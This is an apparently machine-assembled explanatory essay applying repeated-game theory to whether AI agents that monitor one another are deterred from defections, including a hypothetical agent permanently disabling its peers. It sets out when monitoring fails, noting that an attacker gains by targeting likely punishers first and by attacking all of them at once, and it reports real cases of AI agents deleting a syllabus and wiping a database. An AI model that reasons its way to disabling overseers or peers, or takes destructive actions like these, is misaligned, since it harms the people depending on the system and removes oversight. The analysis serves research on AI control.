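# Does mutual monitoring among AI agents deter defection when one defection is unrecoverable?

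## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In mutual monitoring, the agents bound by a rule also watch one another for breaches. Countries that have signed an arms treaty do this, and so do neighbours who share a well. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, could do it too. Monitoring is harder to rely on when nobody can undo a breach, because much of what makes it effective happens after the breach.

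Suppose five AI agents, A to E, each run part of a shared computing system. Any of them can skim, which means quietly using processor time that belongs to the others. The others can notice this, and the skimmer can give the time back. Any of them can also permanently disable the other four. Both acts are defections, meaning that the agent breaks the agreed rule for its own gain at the others' expense. Disabling the others is also an unrecoverable defection, meaning that if it succeeds, the others permanently lose the ability to restore the earlier state. It is fairly easy to see how monitoring might deter skimming, but much less clear whether it deters an agent from disabling the others.

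The example is invented, but settings like it are becoming common. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a shift from one model serving one user to many systems interacting with one another, often with partly conflicting interests. Human societies have norms, laws and institutions to govern such interactions, and the foundation notes that AI agents mostly lack equivalents.

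Some writers propose using rival AIs to check one another. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, wants to reward AIs for exposing their rivals' faults. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) arranges decisions so that at least two agents are responsible for any harm, as a defence against a single rogue agent. Others expect such checks to fail because the agents will collude or the checks will have side effects. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), for example, showing AI agents the monitoring and punishment of their peers increased the group's losses from an attack.

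### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

Skimming has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game-theory model of a temptation to cheat. Suppose two of the five agents, A and B, each choose whether to skim on a single day. If both cooperate, meaning they keep to their own shares, each gets 3 units of value. If both skim, they get in each other's way and each gets 1. If only one skims, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table below shows these illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

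| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, skimming brings A 5 instead of 3. If B skims, skimming brings A 1 instead of 0. So A does better by skimming whatever B does. The same goes for B, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs in the same order give the same result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows in *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). (These payoffs also meet a second condition that theorists usually add for repeated play: 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0, so A and B can't do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.)

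A has no reason to hold back in the one-day game, but repetition can provide one. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. John Nash recognized most of the important points when he commented on a draft of their report. If the game has no fixed end, each player can threaten to answer one defection by defecting forever after, a strategy now called GRIM. When both players do this, neither gains by cheating, provided the future matters enough to them.

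The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight an agent puts on the next period relative to this one. A payoff of v every day forever is worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, steady cooperation at 3 a day is worth 30. If A skims today against a partner playing GRIM, it gets 5 now and 1 a day from tomorrow, worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so a patient agent does better by cooperating. With δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth only 3.75 and skimming is worth 5.25, so an impatient agent skims.

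δ can stand for a preference for earlier rewards or for the chance that the game continues. As Nash also noticed, the choice makes little mathematical difference, so a risk that the game will end lowers δ just as impatience does. An AI agent that values every day equally, but has a 50% chance each night of being replaced by its owner, should act as if δ were 0.5.

The folk theorem is a family of results, built on this reasoning, showing that patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening future punishment. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many outcomes between the two.

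Language models respond to the discount factor, but not all in the same way. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had models play a repeated donation game with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and most of them cooperated more as the factor rose, especially the models built for reasoning. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that the game would end after each round. Google's Gemini models became less cooperative as that chance rose, and at 75% they defected unconditionally. OpenAI's models became more forgiving when it rose from 10% to 25%, though in theory they should have become less forgiving. Monitors built by different companies may therefore give different weight to a future punishment. These toy games don't support much more extrapolation than that, since the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that models have probably met them in training and that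 small changes of framing can change the models' behavior.

The textbook version of the repeated game also gives every player a full record of past moves. Real agents have to monitor each other to get that record. The textbook version also keeps players from knowing which round is the last. If A and B both know that the game stops on day 100, neither can be punished later for skimming that day, so both skim. Cooperating on day 99 then can't change what happens on day 100, so both skim on day 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to day 1. An agent that can disable the others can choose which day is the last.

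### Punishment, interdiction and accidents

GRIM works through punishment, meaning that the others penalize the defector after the defection has happened. For example, B might find the missing processor time in the logs and cut A's share the following week. Interdiction means stopping a defection after it has begun and before its damage is complete, as when B sees A sending shutdown commands and revokes A's access before they take effect.

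Military strategists make a similar distinction, which *Beyond deterrence* traces to Glenn Snyder's 1961 work. A defender can deter by punishment, threatening harm far greater than the attacker's gain, or by denial, preventing the attack from succeeding. Interdiction is a form of denial because it stops attempts. It can also deter them, since an agent that expects to fail has less reason to try.

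Lawmakers face the same choice. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, asks when a state should prevent an act and when it should let people act and penalise them afterwards. Prevention becomes attractive when penalties are unlikely to be imposed or cannot be made large enough. If polluters of a reservoir are hard to catch, the state can fence the reservoir instead. If a firm could do great harm but owns very little, the state can seek an injunction, because a fine the firm can't pay won't deter it. An agent that has just disabled everyone who could fine it is similarly beyond the reach of penalties.

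Shavell also calculates that punishing attempts can deter agents that punishing results cannot. Suppose an act gains someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only when the harm occurs must reach 500 to deter the act, so it cannot deter someone who owns less than that. A certain penalty for the act itself needs to reach only 50. In addition, a group that stops an attempt still exists to punish it.

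Threats of either kind can deter only deliberate acts. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reports that the Claude agent also deleted a year of lecture notes and blamed its own carelessness. If the deletion was an accident, as it appears to have been, no threat would have prevented it, but blocking the delete command would have worked whatever the cause. Penalties also don't deter every agent that acts deliberately. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), some AI agents committed fewer crimes when proof of an offence was certain, but the main offender, which a prompt had incited to offend, continued as before.

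Agents watching from outside may struggle to tell an accidental move from a deliberate one. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of a small Google model play the game with the payoffs above, and flipped each intended move with a probability of 10%. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its partner. Their retaliations fell out of step, and by round 20 the two had settled into mutual defection, which lasted until the game ended in round 30. Such confusion reduces output somewhat when agents retaliate by skimming, but when they retaliate by permanently disabling another agent, no later round can correct the mistake.

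Accidents are partly a problem of deterrence. As the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A fault in B's part of the system might look to C like the start of an attack, and C might then attack in earnest. C is more likely to do so if there is a large first-strike advantage, meaning that attacking first is much better than being attacked first. Deterrence could not have prevented the fault, but it might have prevented C's decision to attack.

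### Three meanings of "unrecoverable"

An act can be unrecoverable because nobody can restore the victims, because nobody remains to punish it, or because it ruins everyone, including the defector. Whether monitoring deters the act depends a good deal on which reason applies.

Suppose A destroys only B. Nobody can bring B back, but C, D and E survive and can shut A out of the system for good. Monitoring can therefore still deter A by making punishment likely, just as people face punishment for murder even though it cannot revive the victim. But when deterrence fails, the loss is permanent. Suppose it has a 1% chance of failing each day. With skimming, that means a repayment about every three months. With the destruction of an agent, the chance of getting through a hundred days without a loss is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

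Now suppose A disables all four, as in the original example, and no human operator or outside agent is in a position to act. No one is left to carry out the threat that made skimming not worthwhile. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this point about nuclear weapons in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Deterring an attack, he wrote, means "being able to strike back in spite of it", an ability now called second-strike capability. A journalist had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers could deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even a dispersed and well-sheltered bomber would have something like one chance in a million of surviving the attack directed at it. Only agents still working after a defection can punish it. If there are none, monitoring has to deter through the prospect of interdiction.

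A third possibility is that A depends on the others, so disabling them would bring down the whole system, including A. Success would then be worth nothing to A, and an agent that understands this and values its own survival has no reason to try, whether or not it is monitored. Monitoring would still help against accidents and against an agent that had misjudged its position. Many people in the 1950s thought nuclear war was like this, and repeated Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter thought this belief was complacent, because a well-planned surprise attack might leave the attacker with damage it could bear. Similarly, A may consider the risk survivable even if B, C, D and E expect shared ruin, and A will base its decision on its own view of the risk.

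### The quantities that decide the matter

When no punishers would remain after a defection, much depends on whether the monitors can stop it in time. Detection lag is the time between the start of a defection and its detection. Response time, r, is the time between detection and effective intervention. Damage time, D, is the time between the start of the defection and the point after which nobody can undo it. Interdiction succeeds only if the detection lag and response time add up to less than D. If the monitors need 4 seconds to notice A's commands and 3 more to cut off its access, they can stop damage that takes 10 seconds but not damage that takes 5.

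Those figures are made up, but some real cases do unfold in seconds. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in 9 seconds. A monitor that raises the alarm by emailing a human would have been too slow to stop it. A good backup would make the damage time far longer, because damage time runs until recovery becomes impossible, not just until the files vanish. None of these times is certain in advance, so A faces a chance of being stopped, which is the interdiction probability x.

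A will weigh that chance against the gain. Skimming earns it 2 extra units for a day. Suppose that disabling the others gives A the output of all five agents, 15 units a day instead of 3. With δ = 0.9, that is worth 150 instead of 30, a gain of 120, so A may accept a risk that would deter it from skimming.

If even one survivor of A's defection can still shut A down, A can lose the prize after winning it, and punishment is a real threat again. That survivor could be one of the five agents, a human operator who controls the power supply, or a copy of B on hardware that A cannot reach.

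## How monitoring deters defections that can be punished later

Skimming is easier to deter through monitoring because the victims are still there the next day and can retaliate. How quickly and reliably they must notice it depends mostly on how much the skimmer cares about later days.

### The retaliation condition

Take A and B's daily game again, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, skimming alone pays 5 and mutual skimming pays 1 each. Suppose B plays GRIM but responds late, so that A can skim for L days before B starts to retaliate. A then earns 5 a day for L days and 1 a day forever after. The first L days are worth 5(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ), and the rest are worth δ^L/(1 − δ). Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Multiplying everything by 1 − δ, A does at least as well by cooperating when

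3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L = 5 − 4δ^L,

which rearranges to δ^L ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If B responds the next day, L is 1 and a δ of 0.5 is enough. If B takes ten days, δ must be about 0.933, because 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.5.

B may also miss some of the skimming altogether. Suppose B responds the next day when it notices, but notices a given day's skimming only with probability q, the detection probability. Skimming once brings A 2 extra units today. If B notices, A loses 2 units a day from tomorrow on, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ). So a single defection does not pay when

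2 ≤ q · δ/(1 − δ) · 2.

At δ = 0.99, δ/(1 − δ) is 99, so a detection chance of about 1% is enough to deter A. Skimming every day doesn't help A, because A expects the same net loss from each day's skimming until B catches it. The required chance rises in proportion to the gain, so if a day's skimming brought A 20 extra units, B would have to notice about 10% of the time.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general version. GRIM, the threat of permanent retaliation, sustains cooperation exactly when (1 − δ) times the one-period gain from defecting is no more than δ times the detection probability times what a player loses per period when cooperation ends. If this condition fails and a defector can always secure at least what mutual defection would give it, no other arrangement based on public information can sustain permanent full cooperation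 either. A can always secure that much, since skimming earns it at least 1 whatever B does. The proof assumes no false alarms and no penalties from outside the game.

The table below applies both conditions to the example.

| δ | Longest lag that still deters, if B always notices | Lowest detection chance that deters, if B responds the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day | 100% |
| 0.9 | 6 days | 11% |
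| 0.99 | 68 days | 1% |
| 0.999 | 692 days | 0.1% |

Patience makes up for slow and weak monitoring, so a monitor that catches only 1 defection in 100 can still deter an agent that expects to be around for a long time. But the AI agent with an even chance of being replaced each night has a δ of 0.5, so to deter it B would have to catch every defection and respond the next day. The calculation also assumes that B can still retaliate, which an unrecoverable defection prevents.

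### Reaction speed in the laboratory

People's behavior fits the theory's emphasis on fast responses. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas with a new anonymous partner each time. Players earned 10 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone. The experimenters varied the payoffs for defecting alone (14 or 18) and for mutual defection (4 or 8).

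In the continuous treatment, players could switch between cooperation and defection at any time, and each saw the other's switches almost at once. Other sessions divided the minute into eight steps, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each step. In the one-shot treatment, they saw it only at the end of the minute. Each combination of choices paid the same per minute in every treatment, so the treatments differed only in how quickly players could respond.

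The median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous play, 25% with eight steps and 0% in the one-shot treatment. Even when the payoffs were least favorable to cooperation (18 for defecting alone, 8 for mutual defection), the median was 81% in continuous play and 0% with eight steps. Players in continuous play typically responded to a defection within 0.62 seconds.

Friedman and Oprea then ran sessions that divided the minute into 2 to 60 steps. With 2 or 4 steps, cooperation never developed. With 60 one-second steps, it came close to the level seen in continuous time. Between these extremes, cooperation fell almost linearly as the reaction lag grew.

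Most pairs in continuous play cooperated until the last few seconds, even though all the players knew when the minute would end and the usual backward reasoning implies defecting from the start. Friedman and Oprea explain this by how little a player can gain from defecting first. If defecting alone earns 18 points and mutual defection earns 4, a player who plans to cooperate to the very end, and to answer any defection, gives up at most 12 points times the reaction lag, measured as a fraction of the minute. With a lag of a hundredth of a minute, that is 0.12 points, compared with the 10 points earned by a full minute of cooperation. When the minute is divided into eight steps, the lag is an eighth of a minute and the loss is at most 1.5 points. People may well ignore a possible loss of 0.12 points but try to defect first to avoid losing 1.5.

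Some players still defected briefly, switching back before their partner could react, which earned them a fraction of a penny each time. Defections before the last ten seconds usually did little lasting harm, because the pair returned to mutual cooperation in 85% of cases.

The subjects were pairs of students who could see each other's moves perfectly and earned about $17.50 each, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. But Friedman and Oprea also cite a case with much larger stakes, a computer system from the early 1990s that let airlines change their fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion, so monitoring can also help a group keep to a bad rule.

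### Why players wait before they punish

With more than two agents, some may learn of a defection before others do. In *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, Kinateder (2009) analyzes a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if all cooperate and a lone defector gets 4. If everyone sees every move immediately, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/3. If players 1 and 3 instead see each other's moves one period late, while player 2 still sees both players' moves immediately, the threshold for players 1 and 3 rises to about 0.414.

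Longer delays raise the required δ further, but it never exceeds 1/2 as long as at least one other player sees each player's moves immediately. After seeing a defection, that player stops cooperating in the next period, which cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2, already less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. In A and B's game, by contrast, the required δ approaches 1 as L grows, because A keeps its full gain until B responds. One player that responds promptly can therefore make up for several slow ones, at least where a single player's retaliation lowers the defector's payoff this much.

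A player who retaliates early in this game loses nothing, since defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the others do. In many other games, punishing a defector lowers the punishers' own payoffs and works only if they act together. Kinateder's general strategy therefore has everyone carry on as before until every player has learned of the defection. They then punish the defector together for a limited time, and afterwards play in a way that compensates the punishers. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to, just as they could if they learned of defections immediately.

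Waiting to retaliate also prevents misunderstandings. If B retaliates against A before C has heard what A did, C may mistake the retaliation for a new defection and start punishing B.

Players find it harder to know how long to wait when lags are random and no player knows what the others have seen. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, solve this by splitting the game into threads. If all news arrives within nine days, the players can run ten threads, one on days 1, 11, 21 and so on, the next on days 2, 12, 22 and so on. On day 11 they respond only to what happened on day 1, which everyone has seen by then. Each thread works like a game without delays, but with a discount factor of δ^10, because ten days pass between its moves. For A and B, δ^10 must therefore be at least 0.5, the same condition as for a ten-day lag.

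When lags have no upper limit, or news may never arrive, spacing the moves of each thread further apart makes it likely, but not certain, that everyone has seen the evidence before anyone acts on it. For two players, Fudenberg and colleagues show that patient players can still cooperate if the signals are almost always correct and rarely fail to arrive. For larger groups with noisier signals, they let the players exchange messages every period. They also require that when one player has not received the news, somebody else probably has, because if one player is likely never to see anything, the others have little reason not to defect. The method requires every observation to carry a date, as a log entry does, so that players know which period it belongs to.

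### Noisy evidence and false alarms

Delayed evidence can still reveal a defection when it arrives, but some observations never can on their own. Suppose the five agents agree that each will run a heavy job on a random 20% of days. If A runs one today, the others can't tell from that job alone whether A is keeping to the agreement. Only a longer record can show that A runs heavy jobs too often.

In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players cooperate and keep testing whether everyone's record of behavior is consistent with the agreement. They switch to permanent punishment once the evidence against someone is strong enough. The paper compares this to anti-doping programs, which track an athlete's biological markers over time and impose sanctions when clean behavior becomes a sufficiently unlikely explanation for the readings.

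In one version of the test, the group keeps a score for each agent, starting at 1. After each day, the others use the agent's past behavior to estimate how likely it was to act as it did. They divide this by how likely the action was under the agreement, and multiply the score by the result. A complying agent's score does not tend to grow, while the score of an agent that keeps breaking the agreement climbs. The group punishes when any score reaches N/γ, where N is the number of agents and γ is the risk of wrongful punishment that the group accepts. For five agents and a risk of 5%, the trigger is a score of 100. The 5% is the risk over the whole game, however long it lasts.

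The patience condition has the same form as before. The discount factor, raised to the power of the expected detection time, must exceed a threshold. Subtle cheating takes far longer to detect, so Capitaine and colleagues tolerate very small deviations. This does little harm because such deviations gain the cheater little.

This version protects the innocent well, but it guarantees catching only agents that cheat at a steady rate. An agent could comply for a year, build up a good record and then cheat for some time before its totals looked suspicious. The paper's alternative tests fixed blocks of days and ignores everything before the current block. That works against any pattern of cheating, but each new block brings another chance of a false alarm, so the group loses its guarantee for the whole game. An agent can also move its most profitable actions to the start of a block without changing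 the block's totals.

Longer blocks reduce false alarms but give a cheating agent more time before anyone responds. Suppose the five agents want to flag anyone whose share of heavy-job days is off by ten percentage points. The formula in *Test-then-Punish* requires blocks of about 380 days to guarantee a false-alarm chance below 1% per block. In A and B's game, an agent that could skim for 380 days before anyone responded would be deterred only if its δ were at least about 0.998. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so shorter blocks might be enough in practice, but agents clearly have to be much more patient for deterrence to work when the evidence is noisy.

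False alarms also complicate the case for speed. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) studies a firm whose customers can see whether its products turn out well but not how much effort it makes. Even a careful firm sometimes makes a bad product, so customers who punish bad products will sometimes punish a careful firm.

To illustrate their formula, suppose that honest trade is worth 1 per period to the firm and that slacking gains it an extra 0.5. Products turn out badly 10% of the time with high effort and 30% with low effort. If news of quality arrives at once, even a very patient firm can average no more than 0.75 per period. If the news always arrives one period late, the best average rises to about 0.875, because the threat of one punishment can then deter slacking in two periods. An unpredictable delay helps less. If the news is equally likely to arrive at once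 or two periods late, the average delay is still one period, but the best average is only about 0.857.

A group with unreliable evidence may do better to review it at regular intervals than to react to each item, because it loses less to mistaken punishments. Only patient players get this benefit, and it does not justify slow monitoring in general.

### Getting the evidence to those who punish

Monitoring doesn't deter defection if the observer can neither punish it nor tell an agent that can. In each round of the donation game from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, discussed earlier, a donor decides whether to give up c so that a recipient gets a larger benefit b, and the same two agents never meet again. If only those two see the donor's choice, universal defection is the only equilibrium, even if the game never ends and the agents are very patient. The recipient never gets a chance to punish a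 donor that defected, and the agents that meet the donor later don't know about the defection.

If everyone sees every choice, agents can refuse to help known defectors, which makes cooperation possible when δ is at least c/b. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the same threshold applies if only the recipient sees the choice but reports it truthfully to everyone. But the reports don't deter defection if everyone ignores them.

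Agents that cannot address the whole group must relay reports through others, who may tamper with them. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers players in a network who can see and message only their neighbors. A folk theorem holds, whatever the payoffs, if and only if the network stays connected after any one player is removed.

Suppose agents A to E form a line and A skims. B sees it, but D and E can learn of it only through C, which could drop or change the report. Linking E to A turns the line into a ring, so news can travel both ways around. An agent might also invent a defection to collect the reward that punishers receive. In Benso's protocol, agents send the same message to several neighbors at once and attach random numbers as authentication keys, which helps the others detect a lie. The proof assumes that only one agent departs from the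 protocol at a time, but in the ring, B and E could together hide A's skimming from C and D.

### Very large groups

Cooperation can also fail because one agent's behavior is hard to detect in a large group. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, study games in which the players' signals reveal very little about any one player. They measure this with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect individuals' data. A signal meets the standard if changing one player's action can change the probability of any observation by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount γ (not the γ in the test above).

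For a fixed discount factor, if ε and γ are small enough, every equilibrium of the repeated game consists of approximate equilibria of the one-round game. In the skimming game, nearly everyone then skims, as they would if the game lasted only one round. Pai and colleagues argue that in many large games ε and γ naturally shrink toward zero as the number of players grows. A group that deliberately blurred its monitoring data to protect members' privacy could have the same problem.

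As a rough illustration, suppose 10,000 agents share a pool of processor time and see only a noisy figure for total use. One skimmer barely affects the total, so assume it raises the chance of an alarm by 0.1 percentage points. With δ = 0.99 and the earlier payoffs, an agent that skims gains 2 units now and loses an expected 0.001 × 198, or about 0.2 units, later. Every agent can do this calculation, so they all skim.

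The ordinary folk theorems are still correct, because they apply to a fixed group with fixed signals as the players become more and more patient. Here the players' discount factor δ would have to be above 0.999, and a group ten times larger might need an even higher δ.

A group that keeps a separate record for each agent can detect one agent's skimming however many others there are. The risk of false alarms grows with the number of records, however. Under *Test-then-Punish*, a group of 10,000 that wants to keep its overall risk of wrongful punishment at 5% must raise the score that triggers punishment from 100 to 200,000. But the score of an agent that cheats steadily grows roughly exponentially, so reaching the higher trigger should take less than three times as long.

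## Why an unrecoverable defection removes the threat of later punishment

If an agent disables the others, none are left to punish it, so only the chance that they stop the attempt can deter it. How high that chance must be depends on what the agent would gain from success and lose by failure.

### The required interdiction probability

Suppose A gets v a day for as long as it cooperates. If it tries to disable the others and succeeds, it gets w a day from then on. If the others stop the attempt, they cut A's share permanently and it gets z a day. They stop it with probability x, the interdiction probability. With the same discounting as for skimming, the attempt does not pay when

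v/(1 − δ) ≥ x · z/(1 − δ) + (1 − x) · w/(1 − δ).

Every term contains 1/(1 − δ), which cancels. That leaves v ≥ xz + (1 − x)w, or

x ≥ (w − v)/(w − z) = x*.

This x* is the required interdiction probability, the lowest x at which attempting the defection is no better than cooperating. With the familiar payoffs of 3 for cooperating, 5 for defecting successfully and 1 after a failure, x* is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An agent with a δ of 0.99 would refrain from skimming if the others had a 1% chance of noticing, but to deter it from an unrecoverable defection with the same payoffs, they must stop half of all attempts.

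More patience doesn't help deter an unrecoverable defection. With skimming, patience made up for weak monitoring because the gain lasted one day and the punishment lasted forever. Here both last forever, so x* is 0.5 whether δ is 0.5 or 0.999.

A larger prize raises x*. If A takes over the output of all five agents and gets 15 a day, x* is 12/14, or about 0.86. At 21 a day it is 0.9, and at 201 a day it is 0.99. But x* depends on how much A values the prize. An agent that needs 3 units a day for its task and has no use for more would gain nothing from 201, so its x* would be zero.

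What happens to A after a failed attempt matters just as much. Suppose the others block A's shutdown commands but let it carry on as before. Then z equals v and x* is 1, so no interdiction probability below 1 deters A, because it can try again. If the monitors stop 99% of attempts and A makes one every day, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding within a year. Blocking can deter an agent only if a failed attempt also brings it a lasting loss, such as removal from the system.

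### Survivors who can still punish

Some attempts that get past the monitors may still leave someone able to punish A. Let s be the probability that, after a successful attack, survivors can force A down to z straight away. A then ends up with z in two ways, either because the others stop the attempt or because they fail to stop it and the survivors punish it afterwards. The condition becomes

x + (1 − x)s ≥ x*.

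The table lists the required interdiction probability for several prizes, and the value of s that would compensate if the monitors stopped only half of all attempts. Cooperation is still worth 3 and failure 1.

| Daily prize, w | Required interdiction probability, x* | Lowest s that deters if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 15 | 86% | 71% |
| 21 | 90% | 80% |
| 201 | 99% | 98% |

If the survivors need L days to act, A enjoys the prize in the meantime, and the s in the condition becomes s · δ^L. Patience therefore matters again, but only for this part of the deterrent. With the prize of 15 and an x of 0.5, an agent with a δ of 0.99 would still refrain if the survivors needed 30 days, provided they were at least about 97% likely to act. With a δ of 0.9, even certain punishment fails to deter if it takes more than three days.

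For skimming, s is close to 1, because the victims lose some processor time but can still cut A's share. Disabling the other agents lowers s directly. A can also choose its targets, and it has every reason to start with the agents best able to punish it. The number of agents that could punish A today is therefore a poor guide to how many could do so after an attack. If each of the four victims has a 10% chance of surviving with the power to shut A down, and their fates are independent, then s is about 34%. If a single flaw in shared software disables either all four or none, s is 10%.

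An agent that has already decided to attack therefore has a reason to disable all four others instead of one, and it also gains more by doing so. Punishment by survivors can deter a limited attack while making a total one more attractive by comparison.

### When patience leads to conflict

In the calculation above, patience makes no difference to an unrecoverable defection. In some other models, patient players fight where impatient ones would settle. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed that in a model of conflict over time, the waste from conflict can grow as the players value the future more.

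*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) illustrates the reason with a model in which two sides compete for a prize in every period. Both must pay for arms to keep their bargaining position, and they can either split the prize peacefully or fight. Fighting destroys part of the current prize, but the winner gets the whole prize in every later period and the loser gets nothing.

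Suppose, for example, that two equally strong sides share a prize of 10 per period, arms cost each side 1 per period, and a fight destroys 40% of one period's prize. Peace gives each side 5 − 1 = 4 per period. A fight gives each side an expected 3 − 1 = 2 now and an even chance of 10 in every later period, when the winner takes the whole prize and no longer has to buy arms. That chance is worth an expected 5 per period. Fighting therefore lowers each side's expected payoff by 2 now and raises it by 1 in each later period, which is worthwhile if the discount factor δ exceeds 2/3. McBride and Skaperdas point out that a threat to retaliate forever can't keep the peace here, because an eliminated loser cannot carry it out.

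They also tested the prediction in a laboratory. Subjects chose between a certain payoff from settling and a conflict with an uncertain outcome, and the experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue. Subjects chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with a single-round game. In an earlier experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, whose approach they followed, a higher chance of continuing a repeated prisoner's dilemma led to more cooperation, so the effect of patience depends on whether the loser remains in the game.

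Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, proves a stronger result about firms. In standard theory, patient firms can keep prices high together by threatening a price war against any firm that undercuts. Wiseman adds the possibility that a firm goes bankrupt and leaves the market for good. Under his conditions, sufficiently patient firms cannot collude. In every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies where no firm gains by changing only its own), a price war starts almost at once, relative to how far ahead the firms look, and lasts until at most one firm remains.

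The proof assumes that any firm can start a price war that will eventually bankrupt its rivals but not necessarily the firm itself, and that firms sharing the market peacefully don't go bankrupt. It also assumes that each firm's financial strength is visible to all and keeps moving at random through its whole range, so every firm is sometimes strong and sometimes weak. No new firms can enter, and firms can't commit to future prices. The last assumption is that, for a firm at its strongest facing rivals at their weakest, the chance of winning a price war multiplied by the monopoly profit exceeds an equal share of the firms' maximum joint profit.

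Suppose two firms share a market worth 10 a day, and a lone survivor would also earn 10. Each firm has a 70% chance of winning a price war when it is strong and its rival is weak. A very patient firm can wait for such a moment and then attack, for an expected payoff close to 7 a day. But both firms can do this, and a market worth 10 a day can't pay each of them 7.

A weak firm would promise its strong rival 7 a day to avoid a war, but once it became strong, it would do better to fight than to keep paying. The strong firm can foresee this and knows that its advantage will fade, so it attacks while it can. If the weak firm could commit to the payments, war would be unnecessary.

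This agrees with the formula for x*. If bankruptcy leaves a firm with nothing, then v is 5, w is 10 and z is 0, so x* is 0.5 and a firm fights when its chance of losing is below one half.

Wiseman finds examples of such fights in business history. In the price war of 1824 to 1826 over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan, Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point cut its fare to zero and gave passengers a free dinner. The competing line, which had much less money, collapsed.

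The exceptions are at least as useful for thinking about AI agents, because they show what lasting peace requires. One exception is when rivals earn more in total if they all survive. If two shops at opposite ends of a street serve different customers, they can earn twice as much together as either could alone. Wiseman's condition then never holds, and the shops can collude indefinitely. In the computing example, A's incentive to disable the others depends largely on whether it could produce 15 a day by itself. If it could run only its own fifth of the system, it would gain nothing by disabling them.

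The threat of new entrants can also deter existing firms from attacking one another. A newcomer might enter a market with a single firm but stay out of one where several firms would fight it together, so the existing firms have a reason to keep one another in business. An operator who could launch new agents after an attack might have a similar effect on A.

A third exception arises when elimination is not permanent. In the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business, so a price war could not remove a competitor. Wiseman notes that the usual threats of punishment then work again.

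His theorem concerns very patient firms. At moderate levels of patience, he finds that more patience can either help or hurt collusion, because a more patient firm cares more about both losing future cartel profits and winning a future monopoly. The result is a reason not to count on patience in AI agents, but it does not show that patient agents will always attack each other.

### Whether shared ruin deters

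Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of destroying everyone, including itself, does not deter an agent from attacking in a race. In his model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy it safely gains lasting dominance over the other, so deployment is an unrecoverable defection if the two had agreed to hold back.

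Let V be the value of the prize, I the investment needed to deploy, a the chance that deployment is safe, and C the cost of ruin to each player if it is not. Suppose also that the follower gets no share of the prize. Then

the leader expects aV − (1 − a)C − I,

the follower expects −(1 − a)C.

The leader and the follower both suffer the ruin, so the term (1 − a)C appears in both lines and cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever aV exceeds I, or V > I/a, however bad the ruin would be.

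Suppose I is 1, a is 0.5 and C is 100. Leading beats following when the prize exceeds 2, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only when the prize exceeds (1 + 0.5 × 100)/0.5 = 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose. With a prize of 50, the leader expects 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and the follower expects −50, so each player would rather lead, although both would have 0 if neither deployed.

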